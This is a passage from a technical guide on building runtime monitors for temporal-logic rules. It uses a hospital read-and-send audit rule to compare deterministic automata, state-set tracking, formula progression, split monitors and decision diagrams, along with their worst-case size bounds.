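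Rule A is a variant of a textbook example, the rule that the n-th letter from the end must be a 1. Aceto and colleagues also use that example, which takes n + 1 states in a nondeterministic monitor and $2^n$ in a deterministic one. Rabin and Scott's construction turns any nondeterministic automaton with n states into a deterministic one with at most $2^n$, and Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer showed in 1971 that no better general bound exists. Rule A has k + 2 states, which could produce at most $2^{k+2}$ sets, and it comes within a factor of four of that maximum.

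The deterministic monitor is larger, but it needs only one table lookup per event. Following all the runs of an n-state nondeterministic monitor can take up to n² steps per event, according to Aceto and colleagues. Rule A stays far below that worst case, with at most 22 moves per event when k = 20. Tracking the set of possible states as events arrive is therefore a serious alternative to building the whole table.

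### How rewording can remove the cost

The hospital probably meant "within k steps". A deterministic monitor for that rule only has to record the time since the most recent read, because that read's ban on sending ends last. If the rule says "exactly k steps", each read forbids sending at a different moment, so the monitor must keep track of all of them.

The deterministic machine for "within" has a *clear* state, a *violated* state, and k states that count down the events during which a send would be a violation. A read sets the countdown to k from any state except *violated*. An approval or an irrelevant event lowers the countdown by one, and the machine returns to *clear* when it reaches zero. A send during the countdown leads to *violated*. The machine has k + 2 states in total, the same number as the nondeterministic automaton for "exactly".

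| k | "Exactly", nondeterministic | "Exactly", deterministic | Transitions in that automaton | "Within", deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 36 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,025 | 4,100 | 12 |
| 20 | 22 | 1,048,577 | 4,194,308 | 22 |

An auditor who checked one transition per second would need a little over an hour for k = 10 and seven weeks without stopping for k = 20. If the specification uses "within" instead, checking the 88 transitions for k = 20 would take about a minute and a half.

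The rule's owner has to approve the change, because it alters which traces the monitor flags. A very large monitor is still a good reason to ask the owner whether the rule's wording is right, since a rule that requires a complete record of recent events may be stranger than its author realised.

### From formula to monitor in Spot

Few people draw these automata by hand. *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, a documentation page for the temporal logic toolkit Spot, describes a five-step procedure for generating them. Spot interprets formulas over infinite traces, so the procedure starts from a Büchi automaton, a nondeterministic automaton that accepts an infinite trace if some run visits marked states infinitely often.

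1. Translate the formula into a variant of a Büchi automaton that puts the marks on transitions.
2. Remove the groups of states from which no run can reach a loop that satisfies the acceptance condition. No valid infinite trace can pass through them.
3. Drop the acceptance condition. Every remaining state now means that the trace can still turn out well.
4. Apply the subset construction.
5. Minimise the result.

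Spot's example is a rule that yellow never comes immediately after red. This is Rule A with k = 1, where red is the read and yellow is the send. The monitor has two states rather than the three given by $2^k + 1$, because Spot's monitors have no *violated* state and report an error when no transition is possible. An auditor who compares Spot's output with another tool's should allow for that extra state. For k = 3, the command is `ltl2tgba -D -M 'G(r -> X X X !s)'`, and the minimal monitor in this form has eight states.

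Users request a deterministic monitor with the option `-D`. Without it, Spot builds both a deterministic and a nondeterministic monitor and returns the smaller one, so a user who forgets the option may deploy a nondeterministic monitor.

For Rule A, leaving the option out would save nothing. Spot's automaton accepts the traces that have not broken the rule, while the small automaton with k + 2 states accepts the traces that have. Guessing helps an automaton find one offending read, but not confirm that there is none. Each set of positions from 1 to k gives a trace of 2k events. The first k events are reads at the positions in the set and o elsewhere, and the last k are sends at the other positions and o elsewhere. No send comes k steps after a read, so the automaton must accept the trace. If the accepting runs for two different sets were in the same state after k events, the automaton would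 also accept both traces with their second halves exchanged. But at least one of these new traces has a send k steps after a read. Each of the $2^k$ sets therefore needs its own state, even in a nondeterministic automaton.

Spot also builds monitors for rules that are not safety rules, but such a monitor checks only the strictest safety rule that the formula implies, so it can be weaker than the formula. For "after a press of the button, the red light stays on until the green light comes on", the monitor reports no violation if red stays on forever and green never comes on. Spot would also produce the same monitor for Rule B if someone mistakenly wrote it with "until", as long as each event carries one letter. The monitor would work, but the formula in the file would still be too strict. The command `ltlfilt --safety` shows whether a formula is a safety rule and is worth running before relying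 on the monitor.

A monitor's size also depends on the size of its alphabet, which a state count leaves out. If an event can carry any combination of ten propositions, each state needs 1,024 table entries. Spot avoids listing every combination separately by labelling transitions with conditions, such as "red and not yellow", which cover many combinations.

### Two exponentials from a formula to an automaton

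In size bounds for formulas, n is the length of the formula. For large n, O(n) means at most proportional to n, and Ω(n) means at least proportional to n.

An LTLf formula of length n has a deterministic automaton with at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. The first exponential comes from the translation to a nondeterministic automaton, whose states are sets of subformulas that the rest of the trace must still satisfy. There are at most n subformulas, so there are at most $2^n$ sets. The automaton is nondeterministic because some operators allow a choice, such as whether to fulfil "eventually φ" now or later. The second exponential comes from the subset construction, whose states are sets of these sets.

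Rule A needs only one exponential. A rule with permit numbers needs both. Suppose the hospital's system issues permits with k binary digits, and each trace ends with one message that quotes a permit. The quoted number must match one that the system issued earlier. In LTLf this is

$$\mathsf{F}\Big(\mathit{issue}\wedge\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\ \bigvee_{d\in\{0,1\}}\big(\mathsf{X}^{i}d\wedge\mathsf{F}(\mathit{quote}\wedge\mathsf{X}^{i}d)\big)\Big),$$

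where $\mathsf{X}^i$ stands for i "next" operators. At some *issue* event, each of the k digits that follow is the same as the corresponding digit after *quote*.

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which permit the message will quote and store only that number, which takes about $2^k$ states. A deterministic one has to record which of the $2^k$ possible numbers the system has issued, because quoting a number that belongs to only one of two sets of issued numbers tells them apart. It therefore needs at least $2^{2^k}$ states. That bound is 256 for $k = 3$, and a number with 309 decimal digits for $k = 10$. *The Cost of Monitoring Alone* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses a language of this kind for its lower bounds.

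The formula's length n grows with k², because digit i needs i "next" operators, so the example proves a lower bound of only $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}}$. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, by Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg, reports that the known lower bound for LTL over infinite traces also had the square root, and raises it to $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$, which matches the upper bound.

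The usual reference for monitors is Kupferman and Vardi's *Model checking of safety properties* (2001), which calls an automaton "tight" for a safety rule if it accepts all the rule's bad prefixes. *On the construction of fine automata for safety properties* reports that translating a safety formula into a Büchi automaton is exponential, and translating it into a tight automaton is doubly exponential. Bauer and colleagues credit Kupferman and Vardi with the bound $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$. Kupferman and Rosenberg, however, describe the earlier bound for deterministic automata as the weaker one, with a square root in the exponent, so their paper is the one to cite for the sharper exponent in that translation.

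Even published worst-case formulas need testing. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct both of Kupferman and Rosenberg's families of formulas when implementing them for Spot, and they describe some of the errors as obvious typos. The corrected formulas let users test a tool on inputs designed to produce very large automata.

Ordinary rules usually produce monitors much smaller than the double-exponential worst case. For the LTL formulas in the collection of specification patterns that Bauer and colleagues tested, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. This result is less reassuring because it includes many single-state monitors that can only report "undecided", but it does show that the theoretical bound is no reason to give up before running the tool.

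### Why past-time formulas cost only one exponential

A past-time formula leaves nothing to guess. When an event arrives, the truth of each subformula depends only on that event and on which subformulas were true one event earlier. For "since", the update is

$$(\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi)_t = \psi_t \vee \big(\varphi_t \wedge (\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi)_{t-1}\big).$$

A deterministic monitor for a pure-past formula can store one bit per subformula, recording whether it is true. With n subformulas, the monitor has at most $2^n$ states and doesn't need the subset construction. De Giacomo et al. report this exponential saving for pure-past logic.

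Rule B needs two bits. The first records whether a read still awaits approval. A read sets it, an approval clears it, and other events don't change it. The second records whether the rule has held so far. Of the four combinations, the two in which the rule is already broken are equivalent, so minimisation merges them, leaving the familiar machine with states *clear*, *approval needed* and *violated*.

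Past-time notation cannot make the smallest deterministic automaton smaller. Rule A in past form requires that at every send, the event k steps earlier was not a read. Its monitor still needs a bit for each of the last k events, and minimisation still gives $2^k + 1$ states. A past-time formula of length n gives at most $2^n$ states, and the permit rule needs $2^{2^k}$, so every past-time version of that rule must have length at least $2^k$. With ten digits, that means more than a thousand symbols, and with twenty, more than a million.

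### Monitors as process terms

A monitor can also be a process term, a short program in a notation for communicating systems. In the term r.m, the monitor waits for r and then continues as m. A plus sign offers a choice between branches, and rec x.m names a point to which a later x returns. A branch can also end in a verdict, such as *no* for a violation. Translated into the hospital's letters, a small example from Aceto and colleagues is

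$$\mathsf{rec}\,x.(o.x + r.x + r.s.\mathsf{no}).$$

It flags a send immediately after a read, provided that no send came earlier. The term is nondeterministic because two of its branches start with r. A deterministic equivalent is

$$\mathsf{rec}\,y.(o.y + r.\mathsf{rec}\,x.(o.y + r.x + s.\mathsf{no})).$$

Aceto and colleagues measure a term's size by counting its symbols, excluding brackets and dots. By this count, the first term has size 10 and the second has size 14. Both need three states when drawn as automata without the dead ends.

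The difference grows quickly because a term is a tree, in which a branch can return to an earlier point on itself but cannot share a continuation with another branch. In Rule A's nondeterministic automaton for k = 3, any event leads from state 1 to state 2, and any event leads from state 2 to state 3. The corresponding term needs four branches for the first event and four more on each of those for the second, so it contains sixteen copies of the final s.*no*. For k = 10 it would contain 262,144 copies.

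For a close relative of Rule A, Aceto and colleagues prove that no rewriting avoids this increase in size. In their rule, a special letter marks the end of a word of zeros and ones, and the n-th letter before the mark must be a 1.

| Form of the monitor | Size | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic automaton | n + 2 states | 12 |
| Deterministic automaton | $2^n + 2$ states | 1,026 |
| Nondeterministic term | At least $3 \cdot 2^{n-1}$ symbols | At least 1,536 |
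| Deterministic term | $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$ symbols | |

They show in general that every monitor term of size n with a single kind of final verdict has a deterministic equivalent of size $2^{O(2^n)}$. The term is first converted into a nondeterministic automaton with at most n states. The subset construction then turns this into a deterministic automaton with at most $2^n$ states, and writing that automaton out as a tree adds the second exponential.

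The lower bound nearly matches the upper bound. For some terms of size proportional to n, every deterministic equivalent has size at least about $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n\log n})}}$. The proof uses Marek Chrobak's result about automata over a one-letter alphabet. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which of several loops to follow, so loops of lengths 3, 5 and 7 need about 15 states. A deterministic one has to track its position in all three loops, which takes 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 states. Aceto and colleagues add a second letter, which forces the deterministic term to branch in two at every step before it can return to an earlier point. A long loop thus becomes a tree whose height is the length of the loop, and the number of branches is exponential in that height.

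The second exponential increase does not arise if the monitor is stored as a table of states. The journal version of the paper attributes the increase to the syntax, which cannot express sharing. A system of named equations would avoid it, because several equations could refer to the same name. An auditor should therefore ask whether a supplier's figure for the size of a monitor counts states, transitions or symbols of source code.

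A monitor that can give both "yes" and "no" verdicts needs a check before conversion, because it has no deterministic equivalent if it can reach both on the same trace. The check runs two copies of the monitor on the same events and searches for a reachable combination in which one copy has reported "yes" and the other "no". Aceto and colleagues show that this takes time at most proportional to n⁴ for a monitor of size n. If the search finds no such combination, the monitor has a deterministic equivalent, and the doubly exponential upper bound still applies.

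Parallel monitors are more compact but grow more when converted. They run several components on the same trace and combine the verdicts with "and" or "or", a natural way to write a monitor for twenty rules. The 2019 paper by Aceto and colleagues gives a doubly exponential bound for converting one into an ordinary term and a triply exponential bound for converting it into a deterministic term. Their earlier construction needed four exponentials. They call the new bounds tight. The upper and lower bounds have the same number of exponentials, but the parallel monitors in the proofs have length proportional to k² for bounds that depend on k, so the exponents agree only up to a square root. Here too, the last exponential comes from writing the result as a term, and the deterministic automaton is only doubly exponential in size.

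### Rules on infinite traces

Tracking the set of states the runs could be in is enough for finite traces, because the verdict depends only on which states the runs end in. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if a single run visits marked states infinitely often, but the sequence of sets does not show whether the visits belong to the same run.

A Büchi automaton for the rule that only finitely many reads occur needs two states, p and q. It starts in p, where it can stay on any event. On any event other than a read, it can also move to q, the marked state, where it can continue only as long as no read occurs. On the endless trace r o r o …, where r is a read and o is another event, a run that moves to q cannot continue past the next read, and the run that stays in p never reaches the marked state. The automaton therefore correctly rejects the trace. After successive events, the subset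 construction gives the sets {p}, {p, q}, {p}, {p, q} and so on. If every set containing q is marked, a marked set appears infinitely often, so the new automaton wrongly accepts the trace.

No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for this rule, so a better choice of subsets would not help. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction replaces each set with a tree of sets that records which runs have visited a marked state since the last check. The resulting automaton has a more complicated acceptance condition and up to $2^{O(n \log n)}$ states.

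Later work avoids Safra's trees where possible. One method uses deterministic co-Büchi automata, which accept if the run visits certain states only finitely often. For example, the rule about finitely many reads has a co-Büchi automaton with two states. A read leads to the first state, every other event leads to the second, and the automaton accepts if the run visits the first only finitely often. *Exploiting the Temporal Logic Hierarchy and the Non-Confluence Property for Efficient LTL Synthesis* (2010) splits suitable formulas into parts that have such automata and combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". Boker and Kupferman, in *Translating to Co-Büchi Made Tight, Unified, and Useful*, show that whenever a Büchi automaton with n states has a deterministic co-Büchi equivalent, a fairly simple subset-based construction produces one with $2^{O(n)}$ states.

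Monitors of bad prefixes need none of this. Once a program has removed every state from which no valid infinite trace can continue, a finite trace is a bad prefix exactly when no run survives, leaving the current set of states empty. Bauer and colleagues apply this test to both the rule and its negation. The verdict is "violated" if no run survives for the rule and "satisfied" if none survives for the negation. They then combine the two deterministic automata and minimise the result, whose size stays within two exponentials. For the rule about finitely many reads, neither set is ever empty, so the minimal monitor has one state and always reports "undecided". Safra's construction could not improve that verdict, but it is useful for probabilistic checking, which requires deterministic automata or restricted kinds of nondeterminism.

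### Worst-case sizes

In the table, n is the number of states of an automaton or the length of a formula or term.

| Source form | Target form | Worst-case size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic automaton | Deterministic automaton | $2^n$, optimal | Rabin and Scott; Meyer and Fischer |
| Rule A, "exactly k", k + 2 states | Deterministic automaton | $2^k + 1$, exact | Direct proof |
| Rule A reworded as "within k" | Deterministic automaton | k + 2 | Direct construction |
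| LTL formula | Deterministic automaton on infinite traces | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$, with lower bound $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$ | Kupferman and Rosenberg |
| LTL formula | Three-valued monitor | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | Bauer and colleagues |
| LTL safety formula | Automaton for all bad prefixes | Doubly exponential | Kupferman and Vardi |
| LTLf formula | Deterministic automaton | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$; the permit rule gives the lower bound $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}}$ | Direct proof |
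| Pure-past formula | Deterministic automaton | $2^{O(n)}$ | De Giacomo et al. |
| Monitor term | Deterministic automaton | $O(2^n)$, with lower bound $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n\log n})}$ | Aceto and colleagues |
| Monitor term | Deterministic term | $2^{O(2^n)}$, with lower bound $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n\log n})}}$ | Aceto and colleagues |
| Deterministic automaton | Deterministic term | $2^{O(n)}$, tight | Aceto and colleagues |
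| Parallel monitor term | Ordinary monitor term | $2^{O(n \cdot 2^n)}$ | Aceto and colleagues |
| Parallel monitor term | Deterministic term | $2^{2^{2^{O(n)}}}$ | Aceto and colleagues |
| Büchi automaton with a deterministic co-Büchi equivalent | Deterministic co-Büchi automaton | $2^{O(n)}$, tight | Boker and Kupferman |

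## What to do when the deterministic monitor is too large

For Rule A with k = 20, the deterministic monitor has more than four million transitions, and adding 1 to k doubles that number. At k = 40 it would have about 4.4 trillion, which would take up 35 terabytes at eight bytes each. If the hospital insists on "exactly k steps", its engineers need a monitor that gives the same verdicts without storing the full transition table. The options for k = 20 compare as follows.

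| Monitor | What it stores | Work per event | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deterministic table | 4,194,308 transitions | One lookup | Very little, because only a program can get through the table |
| Set of possible states | 21 bits | One test and one shift | An automaton with 22 states and a few lines of code |
| Progression, which rewrites the formula | At most 275 symbols | A pass over the formula, sometimes with a satisfiability check | The formula that remains, and the rewriting rules |
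| Separate monitors for parts of the rule | 20 automata with 41 states each | 20 lookups | One automaton, since all 20 are nearly identical |
| Decision diagram | About 65 nodes, if the order of the bits is good | 21 small updates | 21 equations |

Few alternatives are faster than a full table that fits into memory. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) reports that, in tests on more than 100,000 random formulas, a finished monitor took about 0.001 milliseconds per event.

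### Tracking the set of possible states

A monitor can keep only the current set of possible states and update it when an event arrives, instead of building every such set in advance. Storing the current set takes n bits of memory for an automaton with n states, one bit for each state. The monitor's verdicts are still deterministic.

For Rule A, the set contains *waiting* at every step, so that bit carries no information. The monitor needs k bits, where bit j is 1 if the event j places back was a read, and one more bit to remember a violation. It handles each event in two steps:

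1. If the event is a send and bit k is 1, report "violated".
2. Move every bit one place along, dropping the old bit k. Set bit 1 to 1 if the event is a read and to 0 otherwise.

With k = 3, the trace r r s s gives:

| Event | Bit 3 before the event | Verdict | Bits 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | Undecided | 1 0 0 |
| r | 0 | Undecided | 1 1 0 |
| s | 0 | Undecided | 0 1 1 |
| s | 1 | Violated | No longer needed |

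The first message is sent one step after one read and two steps after the other, so the rule allows it. The second is sent three steps after the first read, which the rule forbids. The monitor must test before it shifts. If it shifts first, it compares each send with the event k − 1 steps earlier and raises the alarm at the third event of this trace. The trace r r s s is therefore a good test for this kind of monitor.

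d'Amorim and Roșu (2005), in *Efficient Monitoring of ω-languages*, apply the same idea to any Büchi automaton. They prune it as Spot does and report a violation when no possible state is left. They skip the subset construction because an automaton for all bad prefixes may be too large to store. They also merge the states from which no finite trace can produce a violation. One of their automata shrank from 12 states and 51 transitions to a single state, at which point the monitor can stop.

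For Rule A, this version saves nothing, because an automaton for the traces that obey the rule needs $2^k$ states even if it is nondeterministic. The k-bit register comes from the much smaller automaton for violations. Anyone starting from a formula should therefore translate both the rule and its negation, here $\mathsf{F}(r \wedge \mathsf{X}^k s)$, and keep the smaller automaton. If the monitor uses the negation's automaton, it raises the alarm when a marked state enters the set.

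In 2012, Deian Tabakov, Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi tested whether it is better to determinise an automaton before execution or to track sets of its states during execution. They compared 33 ways of turning an automaton into C++ code, using 127 formulas built from standard patterns and 1,200 random ones. To measure how much each monitor slowed execution, they ran 1,000 copies of it beside a simulated circuit that calculated 100² by repeatedly adding one. With few exceptions, determinising and minimising in advance reduced the slowdown, often by orders of magnitude. In most cases the minimal deterministic automaton was smaller than the nondeterministic one, but where it was larger, tracking sets was faster.

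The experiment is a good reason to try determinisation first, but it is weak evidence about Rule A's register. The researchers minimised only the deterministic automata, so the comparison mixes the effects of determinisation and minimisation. Their set-tracking programs also tested the transitions of each possible state separately, which takes far longer than shifting a register. They also found that storing the automaton as a table cut some generated monitors from hundreds of thousands of lines of code to hundreds, usually with some loss of speed. An auditor can check such a table without reading the C++ around it.

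As a compromise, the monitor can store each set the first time it occurs, together with the transitions it has worked out, and look them up afterwards. A log of a million events can produce at most a million and one different sets, however large the full table would be.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

Progression needs no automaton at all. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the trace still has to fulfil. Write P(φ, e) for the result of progressing φ through event e. A letter becomes true if it labels the event and false otherwise, and "not", "and" and "or" stay in place around the progressed parts. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, give these rules for the main temporal operators:

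$$\begin{aligned}
P(\mathsf{G}\varphi,e)&=P(\varphi,e)\wedge\mathsf{G}\varphi\\
P(\mathsf{F}\varphi,e)&=P(\varphi,e)\vee\mathsf{F}\varphi\\
P(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi,e)&=P(\psi,e)\vee\big(P(\varphi,e)\wedge(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

"Always φ" thus becomes "φ as far as this event is concerned, and always φ from the next event on". Rule B also needs "release", whose rule follows from the one for "until", because $\varphi\,\mathsf{R}\,\psi$ means the same as $\neg(\neg\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\neg\psi)$:

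$$P(\varphi\,\mathsf{R}\,\psi,e)=P(\psi,e)\wedge\big(P(\varphi,e)\vee(\varphi\,\mathsf{R}\,\psi)\big).$$

Let B be Rule B, $\mathsf{G}(r \to (a\,\mathsf{R}\,\neg s))$, and let N be its inner part, $a\,\mathsf{R}\,\neg s$, which means "no message until an approval". On the trace r o a s r s, the formula changes as follows.

| Event | What remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| r | N ∧ B | The read creates the obligation N |
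| o | N ∧ B | Nothing has fulfilled or broken N |
| a | B | The approval fulfils N |
| s | B | No obligation is pending |
| r | N ∧ B | The second read creates N again |
| s | false | The message breaks N |

The three formulas B, N ∧ B and false correspond exactly to the states *clear*, *approval needed* and *violated*. For Rule A, the pending obligations record the same information as the register. For example, with k = 3, after the events r r s the pending obligations are "no send at the next event" and "no send at the event after that", and the register contains 0 1 1.

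The formula stays this short only if the program simplifies it. A second consecutive read turns N ∧ B into N ∧ N ∧ B, and every further read adds another N unless the program reduces N ∧ N to N. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) gives the extreme case of "always true", which gains a term at every event without simplification, and favours automata because their run-time behaviour is predictable. In the worst case, a single rewriting step doubles the formula's length. With suitable simplification, the number of different formulas is finite and has the same double-exponential bound as the size of the deterministic automaton.

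Rewriting alone can also miss a violation. Bauer and Falcone's method returns "undecided" unless the formula has become true or false. This is correct only if the program recognises every contradiction as false. For example, $\mathsf{F}a \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg a$ requires an approval and forbids all approvals, so no trace satisfies it. Rewriting it after an irrelevant event leaves it unchanged, so a program that doesn't recognise the contradiction still returns "undecided".

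Winkler and colleagues therefore add a satisfiability check, which determines whether any trace fulfils the remaining formula. At each event their monitor progresses the formula twice, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it went on. If the first result is true, the trace currently satisfies the rule, and the monitor checks whether any continuation satisfies the negation of the second result. If the first result is false, the trace currently violates the rule, and the monitor checks whether any continuation satisfies the second result itself. In both cases the verdict is permanent if no such continuation exists. For a safety rule the monitor can skip the check after a violation, because on finite traces every violation of a safety rule is permanent.

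Anyone implementing the paper's method should correct its rule for "release", which has the two arguments in the wrong order. As printed, the rule would make every "always" formula false at the first event. The paper's worked example uses the correct version.

### How progression compares with automata in practice

Winkler and colleagues published their comparison in September 2026. For the first set of problems, they took public event logs of business processes, used a program to extract rules from each log, and joined each log's rules into one long conjunction. They then monitored up to 100 random traces per log, which gave 3,637 formula-trace pairs. Each method had 180 seconds per pair, including the time to build any automaton.

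| Method | Pairs finished | Share | Median time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton, built with Spot | 2,621 | 72% | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 97% | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 98% | 0.11 s |

The parallel version starts with progression while a second thread builds the automaton, and switches if the automaton is ready in time. It switched in about half of these pairs.

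The gap between 2,621 and 3,535 is large, but it may be due to only a few rules. Whether an automaton can be built within the time limit depends on the formula, not the trace, so one difficult conjunction can cause up to 100 failures, and the 1,016 failures may come from as few as eleven logs. The time limit also favours progression, because the test counts the full time to build the automaton against a single trace. A hospital builds its monitor once and uses it for years, and Winkler and colleagues agree that a longer construction can be worthwhile in that case.

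The second set came from a competition for programs that construct systems from temporal formulas, and had 4,471 pairs with traces of 500 events. Where both methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. But progression finished 966 pairs that automata from a second tool, Lydia, did not, and failed on at least 751 that Lydia's automata finished. For formulas longer than about 1,000 symbols, or with more than about 80 propositions, automata never outperformed progression.

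Whenever progression timed out and the automaton did not, the final verdict was permanent. This is probably because a permanent verdict requires proof that no continuation could change it, and such a proof is harder for the satisfiability checker to produce than a continuation. The slowness is a problem for auditors because they use the monitor to find permanent violations. Safety rules such as A and B avoid it because their violations need no such check.

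Winkler and colleagues also tested rules with arithmetic, such as "x increases at every step, and x is 2 at some point". Such rules are not regular in general, and no method can decide all of them. Progression solved 32 of the 36 problems. Automata solved 19, all of which progression also solved. On those 19, progression took 28% as long as automata. The 36 problems include only 18 distinct ones, each posed once with whole numbers and once with fractions.

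Progression makes the monitor's memory unusually easy for an auditor to understand. After a read, the whole memory is the sentence "no message until an approval, and Rule B from now on". For a long conjunction, the monitor can also report the status of each part, which a single large automaton does not show. But the auditor has to trust more software, namely the rewriting program, its simplifications and the satisfiability checker. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) describes operators' ability to change the formula while the monitor is running as an advantage. An auditor should then insist that the log records each change, because otherwise nobody can tell which rule produced a verdict.

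### Splitting a rule into separate monitors

Suppose twenty hospital departments each have their own Rule B, with their own reads, approvals and messages. A single deterministic monitor for all twenty must record which departments still await an approval. This takes $2^{20}$ states, plus one for *violated*, the same number as Rule A with k = 20. Twenty separate monitors with three states each need 60 states in total, and an alarm shows which department broke the rule.

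Rule A can also be split. With k = 20, a read at event 1 can only clash with a send at event 21, and a read at event 21 only with a send at event 41. One monitor can check events 1, 21, 41 and so on, a second can check events 2, 22, 42 and so on, up to a twentieth. Each needs a counter from 1 to 20 and one bit for whether the last event it checked was a read, which gives 40 states plus *violated*. The twenty automata have 820 states in total instead of 1,048,577. They differ only in where the counter starts, so an auditor has only one set of 164 transitions to read. LTLf cannot express these partial rules because they depend on counting positions in the trace, so the automata have to be generated directly.

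Splitting can delay or prevent the detection of a violation if the rules conflict. Suppose one rule requires a message after every read, $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}s)$, and another forbids all messages after a read, $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{G}\neg s)$. After the first read, no continuation satisfies both, so a monitor for the conjunction immediately reports "permanently violated". The separate monitors report "currently violated" for the first rule and "currently satisfied" for the second. Neither reports a permanent violation unless the system later sends a message, at which point the second monitor does.

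The delay can also be short. d'Amorim and Roșu give two rules for infinite traces, one of which can require p to be true from some point on, and the other can require it to be false. Once a trace has triggered both requirements, the next event must violate one of them. Separate monitors detect the conflict at that event, while a monitor for the conjunction detects it one event earlier.

On finite traces, a set of safety rules can be split into separate monitors that together catch every violation a combined monitor would. A trace that violates the conjunction violates at least one of the rules. Because that rule is a safety rule, the violation is already permanent, and the rule's own monitor reports it. The twenty departments and the twenty pieces of Rule A can therefore be monitored separately. Rules that demand something "eventually" should be kept together with rules that might prevent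 it.

### Encoding the monitor as a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function as a graph. Each node tests one bit, and its two arrows, one for each value, lead to the next test or to the answer. Identical parts of the graph are stored only once, so the diagram can be far smaller than a table of all cases.

Decision diagrams help most directly with large alphabets, where a plain table needs an entry for every combination of propositions. Spot can store a diagram for each state that tests only the propositions relevant to that state and leads to the next one. Winkler and colleagues used this format, but Spot still ran out of time on 1,016 of the business-process pairs because storing transitions more compactly does not reduce the number of states.

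For Rule A, the states themselves have to go into the diagram. Let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be the bits of the register, let v record a violation, and let a prime mark the value after the event:

$$b_1' = r,\qquad b_{j+1}' = b_j,\qquad v' = v \vee (b_k \wedge s).$$

For k = 20, these 21 equations describe all the transitions, and an auditor can read them in a minute. A diagram that tests each $b_j$ together with $b_{j+1}'$ needs three nodes per pair, or about 65 in total. If it tests all the old bits before any of the new ones, it has to distinguish every combination of nineteen old bits, which takes more than 500,000 nodes. Two tools can therefore report very different sizes for the same monitor, and a large diagram does not mean that the rule is complicated. Even the small diagram is tedious to read node by node, but a program can use it to answer questions about all the states at once, such as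 whether any trace without a read reaches a violation.

Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi found that a related shortcut can leave a monitor nondeterministic. For some of their monitors, they treated each condition on a transition, such as "p" or "not q", as a letter of the alphabet. The subset construction then gave each state one next state per condition. But a single event can satisfy both "p" and "not q", so the monitor could still have several next states for that event. An auditor who sees conditions on the transitions should check that no event satisfies two conditions that lead from the same state to different next states.

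### Automata whose guesses need no knowledge of the future

A nondeterministic automaton is history-deterministic if a fixed strategy, called a resolver, can choose each transition from the run so far and the current event, and produce an accepting run for every trace that has one. Rule A's automaton is not history-deterministic, because the right choice at a read depends on whether a send will follow k steps later, which is not yet known.

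Casares, Prakash and Thejaswini (2026), in *History-Deterministic Büchi Automata are Succinct*, describe an older history-deterministic automaton that cannot be made deterministic by deleting transitions without changing the rule it checks. It reads infinite traces made of the pairs xa and xb, and accepts those in which two consecutive pairs are the same infinitely often. After an x, the automaton sometimes has to guess whether a or b comes next. A resolver that alternates its guesses is right at least once whenever a pair repeats, so it eventually makes progress on every trace that the automaton should accept. The automaton has seven states, but a different, deterministic automaton for the same rule needs only four.

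Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced history-deterministic automata in 2006, and for years nobody knew whether a Büchi automaton of this kind could be smaller than every deterministic equivalent. Casares and colleagues found one with 65 states for which every deterministic Büchi equivalent has at least 66. They first used a solver to check whether the 66-state automaton could be reduced to 65 states, but the solver ran out of memory. They then proved by hand that most of the states are necessary. This reduced the problem to a much smaller one about automata on finite words, and they used a program to rule out every solution with four states.

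Saving one state out of 66 makes no practical difference, but the result matters because it shows that a gap exists. The largest possible gap is still unknown, though earlier work had proved that a deterministic equivalent never needs more than about the square of the original number of states. For co-Büchi automata, the saving can be exponential.

On finite traces, using a history-deterministic monitor instead of a deterministic one saves no states. Kuperberg and Majumdar (2018), in *Computing the Width of Non-deterministic Automata*, recall the theorem that a history-deterministic automaton on finite words becomes deterministic if one deletes the right transitions. After any trace, the resolver must be in a state that accepts exactly the continuations that the rule's automaton should accept. If two traces lead it to the same state, they have the same acceptable continuations, so a choice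 that works after one also works after the other. One transition per state and event is therefore enough. A known algorithm tests for history-determinism and deletes the surplus transitions in quadratic time, so it is worth running on any nondeterministic monitor before the subset construction.

If the automaton fails the test, Kuperberg and Majumdar use its width to measure how far it is from passing. The width is the smallest number of states a monitor must track at once to be sure of finding an accepting run whenever one exists. History-deterministic automata have width 1. Their procedure tries sets of one state, then of up to two, and so on until the result can be pruned to a deterministic automaton. For small widths, the procedure can avoid the exponential blow-up of the full construction, although the full construction gives fewer states for some automata.

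The width also explains why one word in Rule A makes such a difference. After k reads in a row, all k counting states and *waiting* are possible. If the monitor drops a counting state, it misses the send that would complete that count, and if it drops *waiting*, it misses every later read. The width is therefore k + 1, or 21 of the 22 states for k = 20, and the procedure builds almost the full subset construction. With "within k steps" in the rule, the monitor needs to keep only the latest read, so the width is 2 for every k.

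## Checking that the deployed monitor matches its specification

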